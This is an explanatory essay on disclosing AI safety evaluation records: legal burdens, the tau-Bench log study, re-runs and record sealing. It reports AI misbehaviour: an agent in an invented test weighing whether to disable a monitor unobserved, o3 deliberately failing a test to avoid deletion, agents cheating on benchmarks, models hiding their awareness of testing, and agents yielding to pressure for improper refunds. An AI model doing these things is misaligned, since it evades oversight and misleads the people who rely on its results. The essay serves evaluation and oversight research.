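# Whether AI developers should have to produce raw safety evaluation records, and what follows when they cannot

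## What a safety evaluation record contains and what it means to produce it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or will do something its developer has forbidden. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on new models and publish summaries of the results in a system card, which is a report on the model. The evaluation record consists of the original files from a test, including its inputs and settings, the version of the model, every output and action, the grader's decisions and the timestamps. Outsiders usually see the summary but can rarely compare it with the record.

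This gap raises two questions. Should a developer have to produce the evaluation record behind a published safety claim, and to whom? If the developer cannot produce it, what may a regulator, a court or an ordinary reader conclude about the claim? The answers depend on what the record contains and what is missing from the system card. Following a single test is the easiest way to see both.

### From 200 runs to one sentence

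In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model will switch off monitoring software that gets in the way of a task. The model works as an agent, meaning it uses software tools to act over many steps. Engineers give it a slow server to speed up, install a monitoring program that uses much of the server's memory, and forbid the agent to touch that program. They run the test 200 times because a model can behave differently each time it gets the same instructions.

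The engineers use a harness, which is software that runs a model through a test, gives it tools and collects the scores. Before the first run, its files hold the instructions, the list of tools, the time limit, the model version and the system prompt (standing instructions given before the task). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, warn that even this part of the record can be hard to reconstruct afterwards, because the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each supply part of what the agent saw. The system card reduces all of this to the phrase "in a simulated server environment". If the system prompt told the agent that security staff were watching, that line might explain the whole result, but readers of the card would not know about it.

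The transcript is the part of the record that shows a run step by step, as the model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it finishes or hits a limit. It may cover a handful of tool calls or thousands. The reasoning matters for safety because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, intent often appears there before it appears in any action. For example, runs 57 and 58 may get the same score even though the agent in run 57 considers killing the monitor and leaves it alone because somebody would notice, while in run 58 the idea never comes up.

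A grader, in this case a second language model, then reads each transcript against a written rubric and decides whether the agent tried to disable the monitor. The developer excludes 16 of the 200 runs because they crashed or ran out of time. The grader flags 10 of the remaining 184. An employee rereads those 10 and reverses 4 of the verdicts after deciding that the agent had only restarted the monitor. That leaves 6 of 184, or 3.3%, and the system card states, "The model attempted to disable monitoring in about 3% of runs."

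Each of these choices may be defensible, but a reader can't check them from the sentence alone. The agent may have gone after the monitor in all 16 discarded runs, since killing the monitor could be what crashed the server. If it did, and the grader was right about the 4 reversed verdicts, the count is 26 of 200, or 13%. The true count would be higher still if the grader missed any cases in the 174 runs it passed, which nobody reread. Such faults do occur. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of one customer-service test and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks.

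### The parts of a complete record

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and they want the grader's input, rubric and decision in it too, because graders vary and matching rules break. For an idea of what a working harness keeps, there is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Inspect writes a log for every task it evaluates, and UK AISI's *Log Files* documents the fields. Adding the human decisions from the invented test, a complete record would contain:

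- the task instructions, the system prompt, the tools and the starting state of the test environment
- the exact model version, its settings, and the harness configuration with its time and step limits
- the transcript of every run, crashed runs included, with errors and timestamps
- the pass criterion, the grader's rubric, the material the grader saw and its verdict on each run
- each later change to a verdict, with the name of the person who made it and the reason
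- a list of the excluded runs and the rule for excluding them
- the calculation that leads from the verdicts to the published number

A developer who accepts a harness's default settings may not have a complete record. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A setting logs every call but takes more storage. Full logs can run to several gigabytes, so Inspect also offers a summary of each run, which drops images from the input, cuts long text in the metadata and keeps the value of a score but not the rest of the grading detail. An auditor who receives only these summaries lacks the full record, even though their contents come from the original log.

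A request for "the logs" is imprecise. According to UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*, Inspect can export the same data with one row per evaluation, per sample (a single test item), per message or per event. A developer could truthfully answer the request with one row per evaluation, and the requester would learn little beyond what is already in the system card.

### What critics said about published reports

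In 2025, outside readers of the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that the published results mostly did not support the conclusion that the models were safe. A report might give scores on biology tests at or above the level of human experts, then state that the model fell below the company's danger threshold, without explaining what score would have crossed it. The readers also objected to how the companies ran the tests. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, and later reported about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts.

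Raw records would address only part of that complaint. An outsider could tell from transcripts whether a model lacked a necessary tool or gave up early, but could not find in them a threshold that the company never stated. Stating a threshold would burden the company far less than releasing logs.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) raises a different objection to alignment assessments, which test whether a model's behaviour fits the intentions of the people responsible for it. It argues that a single alignment score misleads because a product built around the same model may behave quite differently. The paper proposes a study that holds the model fixed and changes only the software around it, from a plain chatbot to one that presents a plan and waits for confirmation. If tests of the bare model were enough, all versions should perform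 about equally. The paper also calls for a "scope-of-claim statement" that lists the deployed configurations for which the evidence holds. Even a flawless record of the 200 runs would not meet this objection, because it would establish how the agent behaved with that prompt and those tools, but not what it does on a customer's server.

### Existence, authenticity and completeness

Anyone who asks for a record has to settle whether it exists, is authentic and is complete. The U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence address each question separately. Under Rule 1008, a jury decides any dispute about whether an asserted document ever existed. To authenticate an item under Rule 901, the party offering it must bring enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other may require the introduction of any other part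 that in fairness belongs with it.

Evaluation logs are hard to authenticate because they are ordinary files on the developer's own machines. UK AISI cautions, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." Inspect has a function for correcting scores that keeps the original value and records the editor's name and reason, so using it would document the changes made by the employee who reversed 4 verdicts. But a user can also read a log, change it and write it back without that function. Rule 901 allows authentication through evidence that describes a process and shows that it produces an accurate result, so an engineer could vouch for the log by explaining how the harness wrote it. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, on the day of the test. The hash would reveal later changes to the file, but not changes made before it was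 published.

An authentic record may still be incomplete. The files for the 184 counted runs could all be genuine while the 16 excluded runs sit in another folder. When someone retries an Inspect test that failed partway, the program writes a new log and leaves the old one in place, so one test can produce several files. Whole tests can also be missing. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers unreported runs of the evaluation on earlier model versions, and reported results that come from a version other than the released one. If the invented test gave 20% on a version from the spring and 3% on the version in the system card, an honest account of the 3% would include the spring record.

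### Who receives the record

Producing evaluation records to the public means publishing them, and developers have reasons to resist this. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Transcripts may also expose trade secrets or personal data, and transcripts of a biological weapons test might help someone build a weapon. For such cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, allows the developer to supply a third party's attestation instead of the details. The public then has a second summary, from someone with less reason to present the model favorably.

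Gated access lets approved researchers or auditors read confidential records under set conditions without publishing them. Kirgis and colleagues propose this together with anonymization, and they want it to be the default expectation whenever a developer releases a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how evaluators with wider access could examine whether a company's automated alignment tests would catch severe misalignment and whether graders can be trusted not to collude with the model in training. They could also examine models that the company keeps for internal use and never describes in a system card. The paper concedes that this work requires access to particularly sensitive systems and a good deal of technical expertise.

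A regulator may have the legal power to demand the record and can keep what it receives confidential. An opponent in a lawsuit works through the court, wants material on a disputed point, and has a strong incentive to find the one bad transcript among the 200. Rule 1006 in the U.S. Courts text matters for this opponent. It lets a party use a summary to prove the content of records too voluminous to examine in court, but the party must make the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine or copy. A developer that offered a system card for that purpose would have to make the transcripts available too. The rule binds only parties to federal litigation, so a company that merely publishes a system card has no duty under it.

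### Five reasons why a record may be missing

From outside, a missing record tells the requester little about why it is missing. In the invented test the reason could be any of these:

| Reason | What happened |
|---|---|
| Never made | The harness saved the verdicts, but the developer had turned off the logging of transcripts |
| Lawfully expired | The developer deleted the transcripts after a year under its ordinary schedule, when no law, contract or lawsuit required it to keep them |
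| Destroyed | An employee deleted the 16 excluded transcripts after a customer had sued |
| Withheld | The developer has all 200 transcripts and refuses to hand them over |
| Altered | Somebody overwrote the 4 reversed verdicts and erased the originals |

The deletion in the second row would be a breach if it happened before the end of a retention duty, which is a legal or contractual duty to keep records for a stated time. Lawyers call it spoliation when a party destroys, alters or fails to preserve evidence that it had a duty to keep.

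Which of the five occurred is a question of fact, but what anyone may infer from it depends on rules that treat the five differently. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 204. Willful Suppression of Evidence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, covers evidence that a party intentionally concealed or destroyed. Judges should give it only where there is some evidence of suppression, and should consider rewording it for altered evidence. A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 203. Party Having Power to Produce Better Evidence* (2023), lets jurors distrust weak evidence from a party that could have offered stronger evidence. A California court approved its use in a case where witnesses testified from memory about the date of a meeting several years earlier and corporate records could have been better evidence. Offering a system card in place of available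 transcripts looks like a similar case.

But a judge should not give this second instruction when nothing indicates that the party had the power to produce better evidence, and a developer has no such power if the transcripts never existed. On their face, these instructions are therefore easier on a developer that logged nothing than on one that logged everything and deleted it. This is a reason to consider requiring developers to create records as well as keep them. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) separately covers lost electronic records.

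### Burdens, inferences and presumptions

Suppose a customer's server fails after the agent disables its monitor. The customer sues the developer, claiming the true rate in the test was far above 3%.

The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point for it to be considered. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code Section 110* (1965) defines the required amount as enough "to avoid a ruling against him on the issue." The customer must therefore offer some evidence, perhaps testimony from a former engineer who remembers what happened in the crashed runs, or lose the point before a jury weighs it.

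The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. If the jurors find the evidence on the true rate evenly balanced, the customer who bears this burden loses. The more familiar phrase "burden of proof" is used in different senses. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 115* (1965) uses it for persuasion alone, while the definitions in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* cover both persuasion and the burden of producing evidence. Section 115 sets the usual standard at a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

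An adverse inference is the conclusion that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt that party. If the developer deleted the 16 transcripts after the customer sued, the jury may conclude, but does not have to, that they showed attacks on the monitor. The developer can offer an innocent explanation. In a passage that the Judicial Council of California cites, the California Supreme Court left trial judges free to adapt the jury instruction to how egregious the destruction was and how strong an inference it supports.

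A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats a fact as established until the other side disproves it. It leaves the decision-maker less choice than an inference does. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 600* (1965) defines a presumption as an assumption that the law requires once certain other facts are established, and an inference as a deduction that a person may reasonably draw. For example, a legislature could require courts to presume that the published rate from a test is too low when the developer fails to produce the test's record.

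The customer's gain from such a provision depends on what the developer must do to rebut the presumption. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the burden of production, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* has the same effect. The developer would have to answer with evidence, such as an engineer's testimony about how the team counted the runs, but the customer would still have to convince the jury and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. A statute can go further and make the developer prove that the 3% was right. California has moved in the other direction. An earlier code made its inference about better evidence a mandatory presumption, but the Judicial Council of California notes that jurors may now choose whether to draw it.

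## The tau-Bench Airline study: what logs showed that scores did not

Demanding evaluation records makes sense only if reading them can change what people conclude from a published score. The best evidence of such a change is a May 2026 case study by Kirgis and ten co-authors from Princeton, UK AISI, Transluce, Apollo Research and elsewhere. They studied tau-Bench Airline, the customer-service test with errors in half of its tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average score of 13 AI models nearly doubled.

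### What the benchmark measures

The company Sierra released tau-Bench in 2024. In the airline version, which has 50 tasks, the agent under test acts as an airline's representative while a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change bookings in a database, and it has a written policy that states, for instance, when a customer may cancel. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the grader checks whether the database ends up in the correct state and, on some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain certain text. The steps the agent took to get there don't affect the score.

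Kirgis and colleagues report pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all five attempts. The measure is harsh, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will succeed five times in a row only about 33% of the time. But an airline wants its agent to handle the same request correctly every time, and the average success rate could be the same for an agent that always fails on a few tasks and one that sometimes fails on every task.

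An agent that succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task scores $\binom{c}{5}/\binom{n}{5}$ on it, the fraction of all groups of five attempts that contain only successes. With exactly five attempts, the task score is 1 if every attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over the tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a wider study by some of the same researchers, ran each task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

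### How the researchers read the logs

Thirteen models attempted 50 tasks five times each, producing at least 3,250 runs. That is a lot to read closely, so the researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across all agents and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often than the weaker ones. A wrong answer key could produce either pattern.

The researchers then had two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge failed runs with Docent, a log-reading tool from Transluce. Each judge received the policy, the transcript and the answer key, and worked through a fixed rubric. It first checked whether the agent had broken the written policy or ignored what the customer wanted. If the agent had done neither, the judge checked whether the answer key contradicted the policy or the database, or whether the task allowed several reasonable readings. It could attribute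 the failure to the benchmark only if it found such a fault, and it had to cite evidence from the transcript. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and concluded that 25 were flawed.

| Type of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects the agent to cancel a flight for a customer who has no qualifying reason |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The instructions do not specify which reservation to cancel |
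| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

The faults in the first row matter most for safety, because an agent could fail those tasks by obeying its policy. A reader who saw only the score could not tell whether a failing agent had been incompetent or had followed its policy.

### What the doubled score means

Average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. This increase is the basis for the claim that the benchmark "under-elicited" performance by nearly 50%, meaning it captured only about half of what the agents could do.

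An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10. The average agent therefore passed about ten tasks consistently either way, and the score nearly doubled because the researchers halved the number of tasks. Nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions of the other 25.

The result may also be circular, because the researchers started from tasks that agents failed, and dropping failed tasks raises any score. However, they identified a specific fault in every task they dropped. After finishing, they also discovered that Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already flagged 24 tasks in the same benchmark, 20 of which were on the researchers' own list.

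A bigger limitation is that the rubric covered only failed runs, so it could not identify undeserved passes. On some tau-Bench tasks, the agent should refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, while the 13 real models averaged 20.8%. Some of the passes in the corrected 40.0% may be undeserved too. Test examples in an agent's software can also inflate scores. According to Princeton's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, the team removed all results for one agent in December 2025 for this reason.

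### Three inferences that a score cannot support alone

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people who rely on a benchmark score usually infer that the score reflects what the model can do, that it will do as well in real use, and that the model is safe to deploy. They give examples from logs where each inference failed.

A scoring error can make a score misrepresent a model's capability. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using their code and data. The Princeton team explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that its grader rejected correct answers from Claude Opus 4.5, in some cases over tiny rounding differences. After Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, pointed out the problem, the team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and dropped a ninth that had become impossible. The score rose from 78% to 95%. The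 errors had been hard to notice when the team built the benchmark because the best agents then scored around 20%. A later, stronger model may expose a fault that also affected earlier results, which is a reason to keep records well after publication.

If a test of dangerous capabilities understates a model's score, the model looks safer than it is, whereas the same kind of error on CORE-Bench only makes it look less useful. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI in which models refused some tasks and stopped working on others without saying so. The scoring counted both as failures, so without the transcripts the researchers might have concluded that the models lacked the skill to carry out attacks. UK AISI's case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, urges others who run safety evaluations to check their transcripts for refusals and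 faulty tools.

Kirgis and colleagues returned to the airline test to study how capability carries over to real use. Real customers will try to talk an agent into breaking the rules, but only some of the simulated ones do. The researchers took the 13 sound tasks in which the customer is told to push for an exception, and had a language model count how often the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade under pressure. The gap is large, but it comes from a small set of tasks, and the paper reports how accurate its AI judges were at finding flawed tasks, not at making this count.

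A pass rate treats all failures alike, even though some matter more for safe deployment. Kirgis and colleagues cite *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier project with several of the same authors, for cases where agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An agent that makes such a mistake gets the same zero as one that politely gives up. Passing runs can hide harm too. In a study of web agents that Kirgis and colleagues describe, agents violated the policy they were supposed to follow in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

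### The proposal to release logs by default

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log reading is rare because it is costly and because skipping it has no consequences. In their view, developers who release a model now ask the public to trust benchmark results without evidence. They propose making the release of logs from internal evaluations the default for new models, major benchmarks and leaderboards. They also call for compatible log formats and a public register of each benchmark's known faults.

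They answer objections about contamination, trade secrets and privacy only with anonymization and gated access. Privacy is probably the easiest to deal with in a test like tau-Bench, where the customers are simulated. Trade secrets are harder, because a reader may need to see the instructions and tools around a model to understand a result. Removing them would protect the company but weaken the analysis.

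Contamination, in which a model gets access to test questions or answers, is a well-founded concern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. standards agency NIST, searched its own logs from a cybersecurity benchmark and found that in at least 0.3% of them the model had succeeded by cheating, for instance by looking up answers online. NIST also cites a result in which performance fell by about 15% when researchers blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks. A published transcript of a successful run would give later models another place to find the answer.

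Evaluators can protect transcripts without keeping them all secret. Princeton encrypts the transcripts on its leaderboard and publishes the means to decrypt them, which should keep them out of automatically collected training data while letting anyone willing to decrypt them read them. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks. For a developer's safety tests, this would work only if someone other than the developer chose the subset or could check the choice. If an evaluator can't share any transcripts, CAISI recommends that it at least disclose its test settings and how it reviewed the runs.

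CAISI also gives two examples of what outsiders learned from shared transcripts. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, agents had found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. The benchmark's maintainers had posted logs of past submissions, so others could measure how much this loophole had affected the rankings. In the second example, CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran a version of the test without internet access, while CAISI had been allowing it. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access.

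### Errors in reading logs

The AI judges in the tau-Bench study made a fair number of mistakes when measured against the researchers' list of 25 flawed tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which 12 were sound, and missed 2 flawed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 9 were sound, and missed 1. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the researchers checked the tasks after the AI judges had produced an initial list. People disagreed too, with the Princeton-led team and the Amazon team reaching different verdicts on 9 of the 50 tasks, even though both could consult the policy and the answer key.

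How much this matters depends on the question being asked. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the agent in the earlier invented test ever disabled the monitoring program. An AI reader that flags too many runs is acceptable, because a person can dismiss the false alarms and one confirmed case answers the question. But an auditor who wants to check the published rate of 3% needs to know about both false alarms and misses, because a few of either could double or halve the figure. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction when they advise evaluators to decide the purpose of a log analysis before starting it.

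Experienced evaluators use both AI and people to review logs. CAISI first had AI reviewers flag too much on purpose, refined its rules by checking their findings manually, and then averaged the confidence scores of several models. It got fewer false alarms after it gave the reviewers the intended solution to each task, which an outsider might not have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the research organization, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, handles about 1,000 runs per model. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people then review those runs and decide on any new scores. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

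Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a transcript for one specific behavior is much easier than acting as an agent, and costs less than running more tests. This is plausible, though some of them have an interest in the claim. They are affiliated with Transluce, Apollo Research, UK AISI and Meridian Labs, which develop log-reading tools, and the paper recommends investing in such tools.

### From useful logs to a legal duty

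A critic could accept all of these findings and still oppose a law, arguing for better tests instead. Kirgis and colleagues answer that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and METR's experience supports them. METR had chosen and checked its 170 tasks with care, but for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) it removed 15 of them and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

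Another option is to let developers read their own logs and publish corrected scores. They have a strong reason to correct a grading error that makes a model look bad at programming, but less reason to search for one that makes a model look incapable of a cyberattack, since finding it could delay a release. This difference in incentives is the strongest argument for letting somebody else read the records. A regulator or a confidential auditor could do this without the records being published.

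The tau-Bench study can't show how often access to raw records would expose a false safety claim. It used a public benchmark and logs from Princeton's own harness, so no developer had withheld anything from the researchers, and the benchmark tests customer service rather than dangerous capabilities. The study calls for a professional norm and does not argue for legal compulsion. A legislature deciding whether to require disclosure would want to know how many published safety results change when an independent reader examines the records, and what producing them costs a developer. Outsiders would need access to developers' records to measure the first.

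## Repeating the test: what a re-run can and cannot replace

An outsider who can't obtain a developer's records may still be able to repeat the test on the same model and compare the results with the published ones. This keeps the developer's old transcripts confidential and gives the outsider a full record of the new runs, including any that crashed. But a re-run is a new experiment, so it is evidence about the published result only if the conditions match.

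### What has to stay the same

To repeat the server test from the invented example, an outsider needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its responses, or at least access to a service that runs them. The instructions, system prompt, tools and harness also have to match, including the time limit. The sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words, have to be the same, and so do any safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain commands before they reach the server. The grader has to match too, because a stricter one will produce a higher rate for the same behavior.

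Developers have reasons to withhold much of this information. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list the model version, the sampling procedure and the details of safety measures among the things a developer may want to keep private. They warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and release another, since the version with the best test results may not sell best. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary ID, so that outsiders could tell versions apart without learning how they differ. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions private, and a developer that hosts the re-run could record them.

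Even an outsider who has the weights may struggle to confirm that they are the right ones. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), repeating this step on a different type of processor can produce a slightly different file, so its hash won't match the original even though nobody has tampered with it. Statistical tests can still distinguish such a file from one that has been tampered with. For one common 4-bit format, the paper's method reliably detected tampering with as little as 0.02% of the weights.

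The software that serves the model can also change its behavior. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely words from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Anyone who re-ran a test through the affected service during that time would have seen incorrect behavior even though the weights were correct.

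### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

Running the same prompt again often produces a different output, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the model Qwen3-235B at that setting. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York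 City."

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the model's arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. This produces tiny differences in the results, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

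The researchers fixed this by rewriting the programs to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of the fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. An outsider would still need matching hardware and software, because the fix doesn't remove differences between types of chip.

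Small differences grow over the course of an agent's run. One changed token can alter a command, which changes what the server returns and how the rest of the run goes. If the tester sets the temperature above zero, the model's choice of tokens is also partly random. An outsider who repeats run 57 will therefore probably not reproduce it, and has to compare rates over many runs.

### Zero in 200 against six in 200

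Suppose the developer had reported 0 harmful actions in 200 runs, and an outsider who repeats the test finds 6 in 200. A count of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 200 clean runs is $(1-p)^{200}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

The developer's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The re-run's rate of 3% has a 95% range of roughly 1% to 6%. Because the two ranges overlap, it is better to test the difference directly.

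Fisher's exact test does this by assuming that both sets of runs have the same underlying rate. There are 6 harmful runs among the 400. If they fell into the two sets at random, the probability that all 6 would land in the outsider's 200 is

$$\frac{\binom{200}{6}}{\binom{400}{6}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1 in 66. This one-sided figure suits an outsider who suspected from the start that the published rate was too low. For a difference in either direction the probability doubles to 0.03. The result is also sensitive to small changes. With 4 harmful runs instead of 6, the one-sided probability would be about 0.06, which many researchers would not treat as evidence of a real difference.

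The 0.015 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It is not the probability that the developer was honest, because there are other possible explanations. The developer may have left out bad runs or updated the model since the test. The outsider's harness may have allowed the agent more time, or its grader may have been stricter. Any of these could produce 0 in one set and 6 in the other. Repeating the test another 2,000 times would give a more precise rate but would not show which explanation is correct.

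With the original record, the outsider could look for the source of the discrepancy by comparing the model versions and settings, then running the new grader on the old transcripts. If the grader flagged 5 of the developer's 200 runs, most of the discrepancy would come from grading. If it flagged none, the outsider would look next at the model, the harness and any excluded runs.

Agreement between two tests can mislead as well, because a re-run repeats the faults of the original. Anyone who had repeated tau-Bench Airline with its original answer keys would have got similarly low scores and might have taken the first results as confirmed.

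### Rare behaviors and the cost of more runs

The rarer a behavior is, the more runs an outsider needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a behavior's rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs in which it never occurs. That is affordable for short chats, but expensive when each run occupies a server for hours and someone has to read the results.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public chats can predict how often models misbehave in real use. They took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share, and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behavior in these replies with the rates in real ChatGPT use. A sample that large has a 95% chance of including at least one instance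 of a behavior that occurs 0.003% of the time.

In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is imprecise but enough to separate common problems from rare ones. The method did much worse on the six categories most closely tied to agents, where the errors were about 37 times larger. Outsiders could repeat the WildChat estimates without seeing any private conversations, but they have to take the comparison with real use on trust because OpenAI released only aggregate figures for it.

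### Retired models and preserved weights

A re-run also requires that the model still exists and that someone is willing to run it. Anthropic says on a help page that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. A lawsuit or investigation can easily last longer than that.

Preserving the weights solves part of the problem. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* dates the announcement to November 4, 2025. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* identifies Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, as the first model to go through the full retirement process. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 to its usual practice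 of shutting old models down, but made no similar commitment for future models. The company explains that operating costs grow roughly in line with the number of models on offer.

For most retired models, then, the weights would be in storage, and a re-run would need the company's cooperation or an order from someone with power over the company. The commitment also covers only models that the company released or used significantly, so it may exclude a version that scored badly and was never used outside testing. Other parts of the test have to match as well as the weights, and the developer can't preserve the original grader if it was another company's model.

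### Models that recognize the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would on a real server. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, based on testing by UK AISI. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

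A re-run is less informative if the agent can tell it is being tested. If the agent leaves the monitor alone because it recognizes a fake server, it will probably do so again in the re-run, and more runs will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it detects a test. If the outsider builds a more realistic server, the agent may interfere with the monitor more often for that reason alone, and the outsider may wrongly accuse the developer of misreporting. Using real conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll do, reduces the problem for chat because such prompts look less like tests, but realistic material for agents is harder to find.

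Transcripts help when the model's reasoning reveals what it is doing. O'Brien describes a chemistry test of OpenAI's o3 that contained a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. A re-run that collected only scores might have seemed to confirm that o3 was bad at chemistry. But disclosure fell to 2.3% of interactions for a newer model, so even a complete set of transcripts may contain few such signs.

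### Rates and past events

A re-run works well for checking a claim about a rate, such as the claim that a model tries to disable monitoring in about 3% of runs. It can't establish whether the developer ran the test before the release date, which 16 runs the developer excluded, or who reversed the 4 verdicts. Only the record or a witness can supply those facts about the past. The same limit applies to a professional auditor and to a party to a lawsuit who receives access to a model instead of its logs.

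Original outputs also allow a stricter check than any re-run. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) took the saved outputs from 1,392 records of simulated sales between AI agents and recalculated the choices and profits that followed, without having the language models generate the text again. Their results matched the recorded values in every case. In the server test, an auditor with the transcripts and recorded verdicts could likewise check exactly how 200 runs produced the figure of "about 3%."

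Some software goes further and replays a whole run from its record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that restarts the agent but feeds it the saved model responses, so chance in the model no longer affects the run. In ten test scenarios, the replay never called a live model. But only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the system couldn't yet substitute saved tool responses.

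### How to seal a record when it is made

Sealing a record makes later changes detectable, but the developer has to do it at the time of the test. The process begins with a hash of each run's record. The harness can link the runs by including the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the record of run *i*, *H* is the hash function and the bars mean the two pieces are joined. *Mandato* (2026) uses such a chain to record the actions of AI agents. If someone edits or removes the record of run 57, its link and all later links no longer match.

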